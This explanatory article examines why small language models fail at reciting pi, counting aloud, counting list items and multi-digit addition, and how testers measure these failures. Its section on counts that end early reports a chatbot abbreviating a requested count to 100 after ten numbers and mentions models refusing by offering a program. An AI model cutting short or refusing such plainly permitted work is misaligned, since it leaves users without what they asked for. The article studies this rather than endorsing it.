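# Why small language models fail at exact arithmetic, long digit strings and counting, and how the failures are measured

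## Four tasks that look alike, and how a language model produces a number

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and it answers a question by continuing the text that contains it. Models small enough to run on a laptop can explain what pi is, describe how to carry in long addition and find the mistake in a student's algebra. Many of them still fail at numerical tasks that require little more than care. Four examples are writing the first 200 digits of pi, writing the numbers from 1 to 100, counting the items in a list, and adding two 30-digit numbers.

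The four tasks look alike because each has exactly one right answer, and that answer consists of digits. They require different abilities, though, so a model can do one correctly and fail at another, and a single weakness with numbers doesn't explain all four failures.

### What each task demands

To write out the digits of pi, a language model has to recite a sequence it memorized in training. The digits follow no pattern that would let it predict the next one from the last few, and a plain request for digits leaves no room for the long calculation that would produce them. The digits already written help only by marking the model's place in the sequence.

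To write the numbers from 1 to 100, a model has to store almost nothing, because each number determines the next. After writing 57, it only needs to apply the rule for adding one to the 57 already in the text. It also has to stop at 100.

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave models the prompt "How many items are inside the brackets? Return only one integer", followed by a list of 3 to 15 items. Nothing in such a list records how many items have gone by, so the model has to keep track of the total internally. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, argue that this sets counting apart from tasks that are merely long. The items in their tests are all identical, so even written notes help little, because nothing ties a note such as "20 so far" to the item it refers to. They compared counting with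 following chains of pointers and streams of updates, where a model can write down the current value at every step. Three models managed these tasks at loads up to several times the longest sequence they could count.

Ait Hou and colleagues also distinguish counting the items in a list from counting the r's in "strawberry", where the letters are part of a larger unit of text, and from sums such as 37 + 86.

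Addition is difficult because the columns depend on one another. The school method adds the columns from right to left and carries a one whenever a column comes to more than 9. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to write the leading digit before any of the columns that could send a carry there. For example, 4,637 + 5,362 is 9,999, but 4,637 + 5,363 is 10,000, so adding one to the last digit changes every digit of the answer and makes it longer. Most carries stop much sooner. The difficult columns are those whose digits sum to 9 or 10, where an error of one wrongly adds or drops a carry. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) calls these close carries and puts them at about one column in five, or roughly six in a sum of two 30-digit numbers.

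### From the question to the digits

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how a model gets from question to answer as a loop. A fixed rule, the tokenisation, first cuts the text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. A token can be a word, part of a word, a digit or a group of digits. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the output of the one before. The fixed numbers used in this arithmetic are the model's parameters, which training sets and which do not change while the model answers.

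The intermediate results are called activations, and they differ from text to text. Any count or carry that the model keeps but that is not written in the text has to be stored in the activations. The top layer produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the layers again. Each run through the layers is called a pass and yields one token. The loop ends when the program picks a special token that marks the end of the reply.

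The model therefore writes the sum of two 30-digit numbers one token at a time, starting with the leading digits. It uses the same layers for every token, whether the token is a comma or a digit that depends on a carry from twenty columns away. It can't change a token it has already written. It can add a correction afterwards, but if the request was for the answer alone, the correction may not count.

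The picking step can involve chance. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", so the same model given the same text produces the same reply every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" comes up in about a third of the runs. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. Sampling is the usual choice because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive.

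Variety is a good reason to sample when the task is an essay, but when the task is reciting pi, it only adds errors. Suppose a model gives the right digit a probability of .99 at each of 200 places. Greedy decoding recites all 200 correctly, while sampling does so in about 13% of runs.

### Kinds of model, and what counts as small

How a model responds to a request also depends on how far its training went. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token over enormous amounts of text. This produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early model that responded to the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" with "The small dog crossed the road." Further training on instructions and fitting responses produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chat windows. A reasoning model is trained further on problems whose answers a program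 can check, and it writes out its working before it answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family with Base, Instruct and Think models at 7 and 32 billion parameters, so a tester can compare all three types from the same maker at the same size.

A tester who ignores the difference will misread results. If a base model responds to "Write the numbers from 1 to 100" with another exercise of the same kind, that is not a counting error, and the same model may continue correctly from "1, 2, 3,". A reasoning model that writes out every column of a sum is doing a different task from a model that must produce the total at once.

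"Small" has no agreed size limit for language models. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) sets it at 7 billion parameters, a practical maximum for running a model locally, and adds that the meaning of the term changes as hardware improves. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) counts a model as small if it runs fast enough for one user on a common consumer device, which in 2025 included most models below 10 billion parameters. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) uses a range of 1 to 12 billion parameters, extended to about 20 billion for some models.

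From here on, "small model" means one with fewer than about 15 billion parameters. This limit is convenient for the number tasks because it includes the 12- and 14-billion-parameter models that researchers have tested alongside larger models from the same families. Some of the best measurements come from models above the limit. For instance, Bie and colleagues measured addition on large commercial models and on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. One has to check whether a 4-billion-parameter model fails in the same way.

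### How small errors compound

All four tasks take many steps, and a long answer is right only if every step is. Suppose the task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{whole answer right}) = q^{n}$$

With a per-step accuracy of q = 0.99, a model completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. With q = 0.999, it does so 90% of the time for 100 steps and 37% of the time for 1,000. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that at q = 0.99 the chance of an error-free run drops below one half at 69 steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show that the success rate falls to a level s after about ln s / ln q steps. For s = 0.5 and q = 0.999 that gives 693 steps, so raising per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point makes the length at which half of runs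 succeed about ten times as long. The same two models would score 90% and 99% on a 10-step test, but about 0.7% and 61% on a 500-step test.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, think this is a large part of why strong models fail at easy tasks. They argue that making such a task longer makes it more tedious but not harder. In their word-counting test, Gemma 3 27B had five tries per problem. It solved 95% of problems when counting one word in a short paragraph and 5% when counting six words in a longer one. The formula predicts a drop of this kind but doesn't explain all of it, because single words are also easier to miss in a long text.

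The calculation assumes that steps are independent, that q stays the same from the first step to the last, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions for the calculation, then test what models actually do. They gave Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters a dictionary that pairs words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. All but the two 4-billion-parameter models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but accuracy fell on later turns. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors in the history, the worse the model did at turn 100. Accuracy still declined somewhat when the history had no errors, so length itself also lowers accuracy.

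This experiment gives stronger evidence than most that early errors cause later ones, because Sinha and colleagues inserted the early errors themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that other studies of the question only observe runs, where a hard problem could cause both the first error and the later ones.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested the formula. They had five large models repeat one operation, in tasks that included addition, and plotted the share of fully correct answers against length. The formula fit none of the 19 curves. Accuracy stayed close to perfect for short answers and then fell much faster than a constant error rate allows. In one of the laws that fit the data, the error rate per step grows with the length of the task. For example, if that rate started at 1 in 1,000 and grew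 by 3% with each step added to the task, a 50-step answer would be right 81% of the time, a 100-step answer 15%, and a 150-step answer almost never. A constant rate of 1 in 1,000 would give 95%, 90% and 86%.

Bie and colleagues nevertheless found that carrying errors within an addition problem were close to independent. They took problems with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and recorded how many of those carries a model got past before its first carrying error. The results for Gemma 3 27B followed the formula closely. The fit was looser elsewhere, and several models made errors less often at the final close carry than the formula predicts.

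Both findings can be true. Bie and colleagues held the number of close carries fixed, which also kept the problem length roughly constant, while Hou and colleagues varied the length. An error rate may rise with problem length and still stay fairly level within problems of similar length.

The formula also depends on what counts as a step. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that most tokens in a text carry almost no risk of error and that errors are concentrated in a few key tokens, so n should count only those. For carrying errors in a 30-digit sum, n would then be about six instead of 30. Despite these reservations, the formula is a good baseline. A tester can measure q on short runs, use it to predict the result of a long run, and check whether the model does better or worse than predicted.

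### Where a wrong answer can come from

If the model does worse or gives a wrong total, the error may come from the model itself, how the tokeniser split the text, chance in decoding, or the marking.

The same model can look strong or weak depending on details unrelated to the arithmetic. Dai and Fan measure a model's counting capacity, the longest sequence length up to which it returns the exact count more often than not. They report the figure for a specific combination of prompt, item format, decoding settings and parser, the program that extracts the number from the reply. One large model counted a row of a's up to 89 when commas separated them but only up to 19 when section signs did.

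Marking can mislead just as easily. When the right sum is 1234, Bie and colleagues accept "1,234" but reject "1 234", written with a space. They also accept a reply that gives 1234 and then settles on 9999. Another tester could justify accepting the spaced number and rejecting the reply that ends on 9999. A count to 100 may stop at 83 only because the reply reached its length limit.

In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) distinguish models that fail a task outright from models that seem to manage it until some small detail changes. A tester can't tell which of these it is from one wrong answer, and has to vary one thing at a time, such as the separator in a list, the decoding method (greedy instead of sampling) or the marking rule. Changing the marking rule takes the least work because it doesn't require running the model again, provided someone kept the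 full replies.

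## Reciting the digits of pi

A model with no calculator and no way to run code recites pi from memory instead of computing it, as shown by how much computation the digits would require and how recitations change with the prompt. Testers can therefore learn from a failed recitation what the model stored and how well the prompt retrieved it, but very little about the model's arithmetic.

### What computing pi would take

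A classic method for calculating pi by hand is the formula that John Machin found in 1706:

$$\pi = 16\arctan\frac{1}{5} - 4\arctan\frac{1}{239}, \qquad \arctan\frac{1}{x} = \frac{1}{x} - \frac{1}{3x^3} + \frac{1}{5x^5} - \cdots$$

In the first series, the powers of 1/5 shrink by a factor of 25 from term to term, so each term adds about 1.4 correct digits and 100 digits take about 72 terms. Every term needs two long divisions, one by 25 to get the next power and one by the next odd number. At 100 digits per division, the total is 72 × 2 × 100 = 14,400 steps, and a single step can be as hard as dividing 1,310 by 143.

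If a model got 99.99% of these steps right, it would finish the first series without an error about 24% of the time. The second series adds about 21 terms and lowers the chance to 16%. Skipping the leading zeros of the later, very small terms would cut the work by about half and raise the chance to 39%.

Even 99.99% is a generous figure, because large models also make errors in basic arithmetic. GPT-5.2, a large commercial model, got 127 × 82 wrong in *Even GPT-5.2 Can’t Count to Five* (2026), and most of the large models that Bie and colleagues tested already made errors when adding 20-digit numbers. A reasoning model would have room to write out the divisions, but anyone reading its working would see them.

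A model might compute each digit of pi inside a single pass. *On the computation of the n^th decimal digit of various transcendental numbers* (Plouffe, 1996) gives a method that finds the nth decimal digit of pi without the digits before it and with very little memory. Its running time grows as n³(log n)³, so the 800th digit takes roughly 1,500 times as long as the 100th. Later methods are faster, but their running time also rises with n, whereas a language model runs the same layers for every token. A model that computed digits this way should therefore break down at about the same digit however the tester worded the prompt.

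An experiment confirms that the earlier digits give no clue to the next one. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter model only on artificial sequences, so it had never seen pi. They then fed it up to a million symbols from each of four binary sequences, each generated by a fixed rule, and measured how many bits it needed to predict each symbol. Guessing takes one bit per symbol. On the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, which looks irregular but depends in a simple way on the binary digits of each position, the number of bits fell to 0.04. On the binary digits of pi it stayed at 1.00 throughout because, they write, "nothing in a prefix reveals the rule".

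### How many digits GPT-2 recited

The best measurement of pi recitation was made on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, counts as a small model today. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tried to recover passages of GPT-2's training text and used pi to show how much the result depends on the prompt. They used greedy decoding and a method similar to beam search, which tracks several continuations at once and looks for the one with the highest overall probability.

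| Prompt | Decoding | Correct digits of pi |
|---|---|---|
| "3.14159" | greedy | 25 |
| "3.14159" | similar to beam search | 500 |
| "pi is 3.14159" | greedy | 799 |
| "e begins 2.7182818, pi begins 3.14159" | greedy | 824 |

Adding the words "pi is" to the prompt gained GPT-2 774 digits, which would not happen if the model were computing pi. GPT-2 had already stored the digits after the 25th, but the bare number did not elicit them. One plausible reason is that many web pages quote pi to a couple of dozen places and then change subject, so after a bare "3.14159…" the most probable next token may not be the next digit. Greedy decoding has to keep that token, while beam search can drop a continuation that proves less probable than the alternatives, which would explain why beam search reached 500 digits from the same prompt.

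Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues count a string as extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most probable continuation. A correct recitation therefore shows that the model has stored the digits, but it may also have stored digits it fails to recite, since another prompt might produce them. Both the 25 digits and the 824 digits are lower bounds on what GPT-2 had stored. The prompt also affected recall of other text. The researchers had found 273 memorized passages by prompting GPT-2 with snippets from the internet, but the original snippets didn't reliably reproduce any of them. GPT-2 reproduced nearly all of them when the prompt contained everything that preceded the passage in its earlier output.

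No one seems to have published a similar test of the small models of 2025 and 2026. GPT-2's score is a poor guide to how they would do, because their developers train them on far more text, often remove duplicates from it, and split digits into tokens differently.

### Room and repetition

A language model doesn't stop reciting pi because it runs out of storage. Each decimal digit carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of information, so 1,000 digits hold about 3,300 bits. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measured the capacity of GPT-style models by training them on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, and enlarging the training set until the models stored no more. They stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, 1,000 digits of pi use the capacity of about 920 parameters, or roughly a millionth of a billion-parameter model.

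The figure is uncertain. The largest model in the capacity table of Morris and colleagues has about 7 million parameters, so applying the rate to models with billions of parameters is an extrapolation. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) derives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from earlier work. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports up to 2 bits per parameter for adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained on top of an existing model, and treats its estimates as lower bounds. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for its own family of models. The disagreement hardly matters for pi, because the 1,000 digits would need only about 4,000 parameters even at 0.8 bits per parameter.

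A passage has to be repeated in the training text for a model to memorize it. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text that take up about 7 terabytes on disk. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 of that. Even good compression falls far short of a factor of 2,000, so the model can't store most of the text word for word.

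In the adapter experiments, using more random sequences with the same number of training steps meant that each sequence was repeated less often. With the largest set, the adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, stored nothing measurable from the sequences in the training steps allowed. It did learn the overall statistics of the tokens, which made even unseen random sequences easier to predict.

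Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues estimated roughly how often a string must appear in training text before a model can reproduce it. One page in GPT-2's training text listed links to the website Reddit, some hundreds of times. They gave three sizes of GPT-2 the opening that all the links shared, drew 10,000 continuations from each model, and checked which links appeared. The 1.5-billion-parameter model produced every link that occurred at least 33 times and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. The medium model, with about a third of a billion parameters, produced about half as many links, and the smallest, with about 120 million, produced none. When they supplied the first six characters of each link's code and switched to beam search, the smallest model produced one link, which occurred 359 times.

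*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters on text from their training set. Each model was given the beginning of a passage and had to produce the next 50 tokens exactly, using greedy decoding. A model ten times as large got 19 percentage points more of the passages right. The success rate also rose steadily with the logarithms of the prompt's length and the number of times a passage occurred in training. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

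The percentages don't apply to ordinary text, because the sample contained far more duplicated passages than the training set does. But Carlini, Lee and colleagues did rule out the explanation that larger models are just better at guessing. GPT-2 models, which were trained on different data, completed only about 6% of the same passages, while the GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Most of the passages that GPT-2 models completed were number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) found that duplication and depth had the same effects in very small models of 2 to 16 layers.

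For pi, this predicts that recitation becomes less reliable with each further stretch of digits, because far more pages quote ten digits than print a thousand. It also predicts that the larger of two models from the same family will recite more digits correctly, and that a prompt containing 50 correct digits will work better than one containing five. Length alone does not prevent accurate recitation. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B, a model well above the small range, reproduced a whole book from a single opening passage. The book is popular, so it occurs many times in the training text, both in whole and in quotations.

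### What follows when recall ends

A model that runs out of stored digits usually keeps writing, and the digits it adds look like the correct ones. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) gives an example from Retro, a model that can look up passages in a large text collection while it writes. The prompt contained the first 100 decimals of pi in groups of ten. With the lookup on, Retro copied the continuation from the retrieved text, and a stretch of its output matches decimals 346 to 464 exactly. With the lookup off, it wrote wrong digits in the same format, such as "5770886953 7988876910".

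When reciting pi, models commonly either write false digits or fall into a loop, writing the same block over and over. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied when models invent answers and when they repeat them, by asking for 25 answers to questions that have at most 15. Smaller Pythia models mostly repeated earlier answers, while larger ones made up new ones. Instruction tuning also shifted models from repeating to inventing. Within a single reply, models usually gave correct answers first, then invented ones, then repeated themselves. When asked about people who don't exist, the models never declined to answer.

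Ivgi and colleagues tested facts, not digits. If the same pattern holds for pi, a small base model under greedy decoding should soon fall into a loop, and an instruction-tuned model should write a longer stretch of false digits before looping. In their tests, sampling at a higher temperature broke up the loops but produced more invented answers and fewer correct ones.

The wrong digits may also tend to be small. In everyday data, about 30% of numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar skew in a large collection of training text. They then gave six open models arithmetic and sequence problems whose answers used all ten digits equally often. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%, and 8 and 9 were rare. The skew was stronger at the first wrong digit of an answer. They traced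 it mainly to a small group of units in the model's last layers, and switching these off corrected some of the wrong answers.

Nobody seems to have checked whether a model's false digits of pi favor the more common digits. That would make sense, since a model that can't recall the next digit has little else to base its output on. A tester would need about 900 false digits to distinguish a frequency of 12% from 10% with reasonable confidence.

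In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) controlled how often a model saw each digit of pi. They trained a 19-million-parameter model from scratch on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π", each paired with two true statements chosen at random, for example that the digit is even or that its name has three letters. They made requests for early digits much more common. Their sampling rule and training length imply that the model saw about 50,000 requests for digit 100, 380 for digit 1,000 and 11 for digit 3,000.

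They then sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits. When the model had not learned a digit, it often produced a plausible false statement, worded as confidently as the true ones. If it made a second statement about the same digit, the two almost always agreed. For example, if the first wrongly described the digit as even, the second was likely to name an even number. Asking a model to confirm its answer in the same conversation is therefore a weak check, because the first answer is part of the text it continues.

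Johnson and colleagues turned this habit into a test. They compared the probability the model gave a statement with the probability it gave the same statement right after making it. The two were about equal for digits the model had learned, but the second was much higher for digits it hadn't. Filtering out statements with a large gap removed false ones more effectively than filtering by probability alone. The method relies on training the model on pairs of answers, so a tester can't apply it as is to a downloaded model.

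### How to test a recitation

The GPT-2 results suggest using at least four prompts: "3.14159" alone, the same digits after "pi is", one that starts with the digits of another constant, and one that gives the first 50 decimals. An instruction-tuned model also needs a plain request, such as "Write the first 500 decimals of pi, digits only". One run per prompt is enough with greedy decoding, but measuring recall with sampling takes many runs.

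The score for each prompt is the position of the first wrong digit, after removing spaces and line breaks. The best score across prompts is a lower bound on what the model has stored, and the spread shows how much the wording matters. It helps to decide beforehand whether the leading 3 and the digits in the prompt count toward the score.

The percentage of correct digits is a poor measure of how well a model recites pi. Random digits match pi one time in ten, so a model that recites 50 digits correctly and then produces 50 random ones would score about 55%. The percentage can also be too low. If the model leaves out digit 60 and recites perfectly from there, almost every later digit counts as wrong. To detect this, an evaluator can search pi for the ten digits that the model gave after the error. If they appear a place or two from their expected position, the model skipped or repeated something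 and then continued correctly.

The same search within the reply finds loops, where the model repeats digits it has already written. Among 1,000 random digits, the chance that some block of ten digits occurs twice is about 1 in 20,000, so a repeated block almost certainly means a loop. A run of one digit is weaker evidence, since pi has six nines in a row starting at the 762nd decimal place.

One control that helps explain a low score is a copying test. The tester puts a fresh string of random digits in the prompt, with the same length and spacing as the recitation, and asks the model to copy it. Copying requires no memory of pi, but the model must still write a long string of digits without losing its place. If it also breaks down after 150 digits when copying, a pi score of 150 may be unrelated to how much of pi it has stored.

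The second control starts in the middle of pi. The prompt gives 20 consecutive digits, such as decimals 201 to 220, says that they come from pi, and asks for the continuation. Twenty digits are more than enough to identify the position. Asking for "the 221st digit" would be worse because it tests counting as well as recall.

Suppose a model recites pi correctly to digit 140 with its best prompt, copies 500 random digits perfectly, and, when given decimals 201 to 220, continues correctly to decimal 260. Then it can write long strings and has stored digits well beyond 140, and its recitation from the start failed because it lost its place. If it can't continue from decimals 201 to 220 either, the later digits may be missing, or 20 digits may be too short a cue. Repeating the test with 100 digits of context helps distinguish these explanations, although a second failure would not prove that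 the digits are absent.

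## Counting aloud to a hundred and writing a set number of items

Counting aloud should be the easiest of the four tasks, because the last number written fully records the count so far. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) treats this skill as a prerequisite for counting, which also requires matching each number to a quantity of things.

### The last number is the whole record

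*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) contains the closest test of counting aloud on small models. Serval gave Qwen3 models a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model wrote a line giving the number of records so far, followed by a code, the sum of two integers and a copied string. The messages didn't contain the running number, but the model could get it by adding one to the number in its previous line. With greedy decoding and no written reasoning, Qwen3-8B wrote all 8,000 numbers correctly over 20 runs, then did so again on a second machine.

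Qwen3-4B made an error in 14 of 20 runs. In another set of runs, it made 17 first errors in 4,408 steps, or about 1 in 260. If that rate were constant, about 68% of counts to 100 would be error-free. A plain count to 100 should succeed more often, because the model has no sums to do between the numbers.

To test what the counter depends on, Serval changed one number in the model's earlier output to be 10 too high, about 100 steps into each run. In all 20 runs, Qwen3-8B continued from the false number and was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true number came before each later message, the model returned to the true number within two steps in every run. If the model had relied on a separate internal count, at least some runs should have recovered without the reminder. But the ledger's rules required the model to carry the previous number forward, so it may have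 had an internal count that it didn't use.

Text between the numbers can break the count. A block of irrelevant prose before each message made Qwen3-8B's counter fail in all 20 runs, and about 63% of its lines had a wrong number. A shorter block that listed codes from earlier records caused the first error sooner, typically at step 18 instead of step 114. In 14 of the 20 runs with this list, the model repeated a number instead of adding one. A prompt that invites comments between the numbers probably makes counting to 100 harder for the same reason.

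### The rule for adding one

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that apply the rule for getting from one item to the next. Attention heads are units in a model's layers that carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. The researchers tested heads on eight kinds of ordered list, including the numbers from 1 to 200, days, months and letters. A head succeeded on "Monday" if it favored "Tuesday" over every other day. They call a head that succeeds on more than half of the items a successor head. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, so even very small models can learn the rule.

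One head can handle both numbers and months because the model represents an item's place in its list separately from the kind of list. Gould and colleagues isolated ten features, one for each last digit. The feature for 2 is active for "2", "32" and "172", and also for "February" and "second". When they subtracted the feature for 5 from the model's representation of "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the head favored "eighth".

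These features suggest why a carry might cause trouble. A last-digit feature holds no information about the tens digit, which changes in the step from 39 to 40 but not in the step from 38 to 39. The heads must use other numerical information too, because they favor items beyond the successor over items before it, and the features don't have this bias. If the bias reached the output, models would skip numbers more often than they repeat them. The repeated numbers in the ledger test are evidence against this, although in that test other text separated one number from the next.

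Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich measured carries directly, using their 300-million-parameter model that was never trained on real text. They fed it the numbers from 2 to 99,999 in order and checked at each point whether it predicted the next number exactly. For steps without a carry, the model was exact by the time it reached three-digit numbers. Steps with one carry, such as 1,239 to 1,240, became exact among the four-digit numbers. Steps with two or more carries, such as 12,399 to 12,400, became exact among the five-digit numbers.

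Because the model had to learn the rule from the sequence itself, these results measure how fast it learned, not how far a model can count. The harder steps are also rarer, since only one step in ten involves a carry and only one in a hundred carries across two or more nines. The model had seen 88 steps without a carry before it reached three-digit numbers, 90 steps with exactly one carry before four-digit numbers, and 100 steps across two or more nines before five-digit numbers. It therefore needed at most about 100 examples of each kind, so carries may take longer to learn mainly because they are rarer. A model trained on ordinary text has seen 39 followed by 40 many times and should rarely get a carry below 100 wrong.

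### Counts that end without a wrong number

Andrew (2026), in *Chatbots will never count to 100, not really*, quotes an exchange in which a user threatened to cancel a ChatGPT subscription if the chatbot skipped any number from zero to one hundred. ChatGPT counted aloud to ten and then said "and so on all the way up to one hundred". Andrew guesses that the training text contains many counts that break off this way, usually at about ten.

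The exchange is an example of one kind of failure, but it isn't evidence of how common that failure is, because people share such replies for being funny. It is also weak evidence about text models, because OpenAI builds separate models for voice, including GPT-Live-1, whose release Dellinger reported in *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* (2026). Every number ChatGPT gave was right, so the failure wasn't a miscount.

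A model can make no wrong step in a count and still not complete it, because it abbreviates, refuses or stops early. These failures have different causes. People often write "1, 2, 3, …, 100", so an abbreviated count may be a good prediction of text even though it isn't what the user asked for. A refusal, such as an offer to write a program that prints the numbers, more likely comes from instruction tuning. An early stop may come from the output limit or from the model ending its reply. Some programs also apply a repetition penalty, which makes tokens already in the text less probable. This makes counting harder, because a count repeats the same commas and digits.

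### Writing a requested number of items

When a model is asked to write the letter A 40 times, the text no longer shows how far the count has got, because each new A looks like the one before. To stop in the right place, the model also has to compare its progress with the number in the request. Psychologists call this a give-N task, and the reverse, reporting how many items a text contains, a how-many task.

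Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025), in *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, gave models both tasks, with targets from 10 to 100 in steps of 10. The items were letters or five-letter words, and every word was a single token for each model. In the main experiment, the same item was repeated throughout. The researchers tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B and three Llama models. Only the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters count as small. The researchers also compared four instructions about counting. The table gives the average error as a share of the target, so 0.05 means an average miss of 5%.

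| Instruction | What the prompt told the model | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 70B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | count carefully, using written numbers or markers | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 1.38 |
| Spontaneous | nothing about how to count | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 1.71 |
| Mental | count "in your mind" but write no markers | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.03 | 0.90 |
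| Forbidden | do not count and write no markers | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 1.32 | 0.79 |

For Llama 70B and QwQ-32B, the spread of the errors is larger than the average error in every condition, so a few replies with very large errors may account for much of the average. The benefit of mental counting is also doubtful. Hou, Zorzi and Testolin report that it was slightly more accurate than spontaneous counting, but only QwQ-32B had a lower average error with it.

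The explicit instruction had its clearest effect on give-N tasks. In valid replies, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no errors, Llama 70B made one and GPT-4.1 made three. QwQ-32B made 57, but these were copying errors. It counted the items in its reasoning, then copied them into the answer without numbering them again.

Numbering works because it turns the task back into counting aloud. A reply such as "1. Q, 2. Q, 3. Q" shows the count at every step. During mental counting, the activations of Llama 70B drifted steadily as the model wrote more items, like a rough internal counter. During explicit counting, the main pattern instead had large dips at multiples of ten. Hou, Zorzi and Testolin infer that a model told to count explicitly relies on the last number it wrote, which fits the false-number result in the ledger test.

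When the models weren't told to count (the spontaneous condition), they almost never numbered their items. Only one give-N reply, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, contained systematic counting. This finding covers only visible text. GPT-5 reasons in text that OpenAI doesn't show, and it may have counted there, since it made no errors on sequences of varied items whether or not it was told to count.

When Dai and Fan asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer large model, how many items a sequence contained, it wrote out its count even though they requested only an integer. In 400 of 460 replies, it was still counting when it reached the output limit. Its counting capacity appeared to be only 39 to 65 items in these tests, but it was 320 to 424 in tests with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

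How-many tasks remained harder than give-N tasks even under the explicit instruction. The model has to keep its place in the given text, usually by copying the items, and it can make a mistake in doing so before it counts anything. GPT-4.1 once miscopied a row of u's and then correctly counted the 32 letters in its copy. In another reply it copied 70 words correctly, numbered only six rows of ten and then wrote that there were seven. Skipped items are a likely source of error, since *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) found that models counting objects in pictures often skip an object but rarely count one twice.

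Llama 70B tended to report too few items when asked how many there were (how-many tasks) and to write too many when asked for a set number (give-N tasks). Hou, Zorzi and Testolin suggest that the Llama models can't compare their internal count with the requested number. They liken the models to children who can recite the numbers but don't know when to stop.

The evidence for small models is more limited. Llama 3B and 8B gave answers in a usable format in only 76% and 84% of trials, and the researchers marked the rest as wrong. They also report no separate error counts for these two models under the explicit instruction. Numbering probably helps small models too, because they can follow the rule for adding one, but the study doesn't establish by how much.

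Developers use the same idea to control the length of a text. *Plan-and-Write* (2025) describes prompting the model to count its words as it writes. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) uses a countdown instead, with a numbered marker for each word from the target down to 1 and an instruction to stop at 0. Because a countdown always ends at 0, the model doesn't need to refer back to the target.

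### A gradual decline or a cliff

The compound-error formula predicts that accuracy declines gradually with length. Hou, Zhou and colleagues found a sharper fall, which they call an accuracy cliff. One of their tasks resembles counting aloud, because the model has to replace every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. The others were addition and the multiplication of strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The researchers usually gave each model 100 problems per length, ten to a prompt, and switched off all tools. The length at which half the answers were fully correct ranged from 7 to 344, depending on the model and task.

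Under the compound-error formula, a model that gets half its answers right at length 100 should get 80% right at length 32 and 20% right at length 232, so the fall from 80% to 20% takes 200 steps. On the measured curves, scaled to the same halfway point, this fall takes between 61 and 155 steps. Every curve is therefore steeper than the formula predicts, but the gentlest ones show little sign of a sudden drop.

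The shape of the curve is uncertain, because four formulas fit the data about equally well. The cause is also unknown. The texts fit easily within the models' context windows, so a full context can't explain the fall. Hou, Zhou and colleagues propose a model from physics in which every step can disturb every other. Their model produces a sudden drop only because they assume these disturbances stay equally strong as the task gets longer. The sudden drop disappears with the scaling that physicists normally use.

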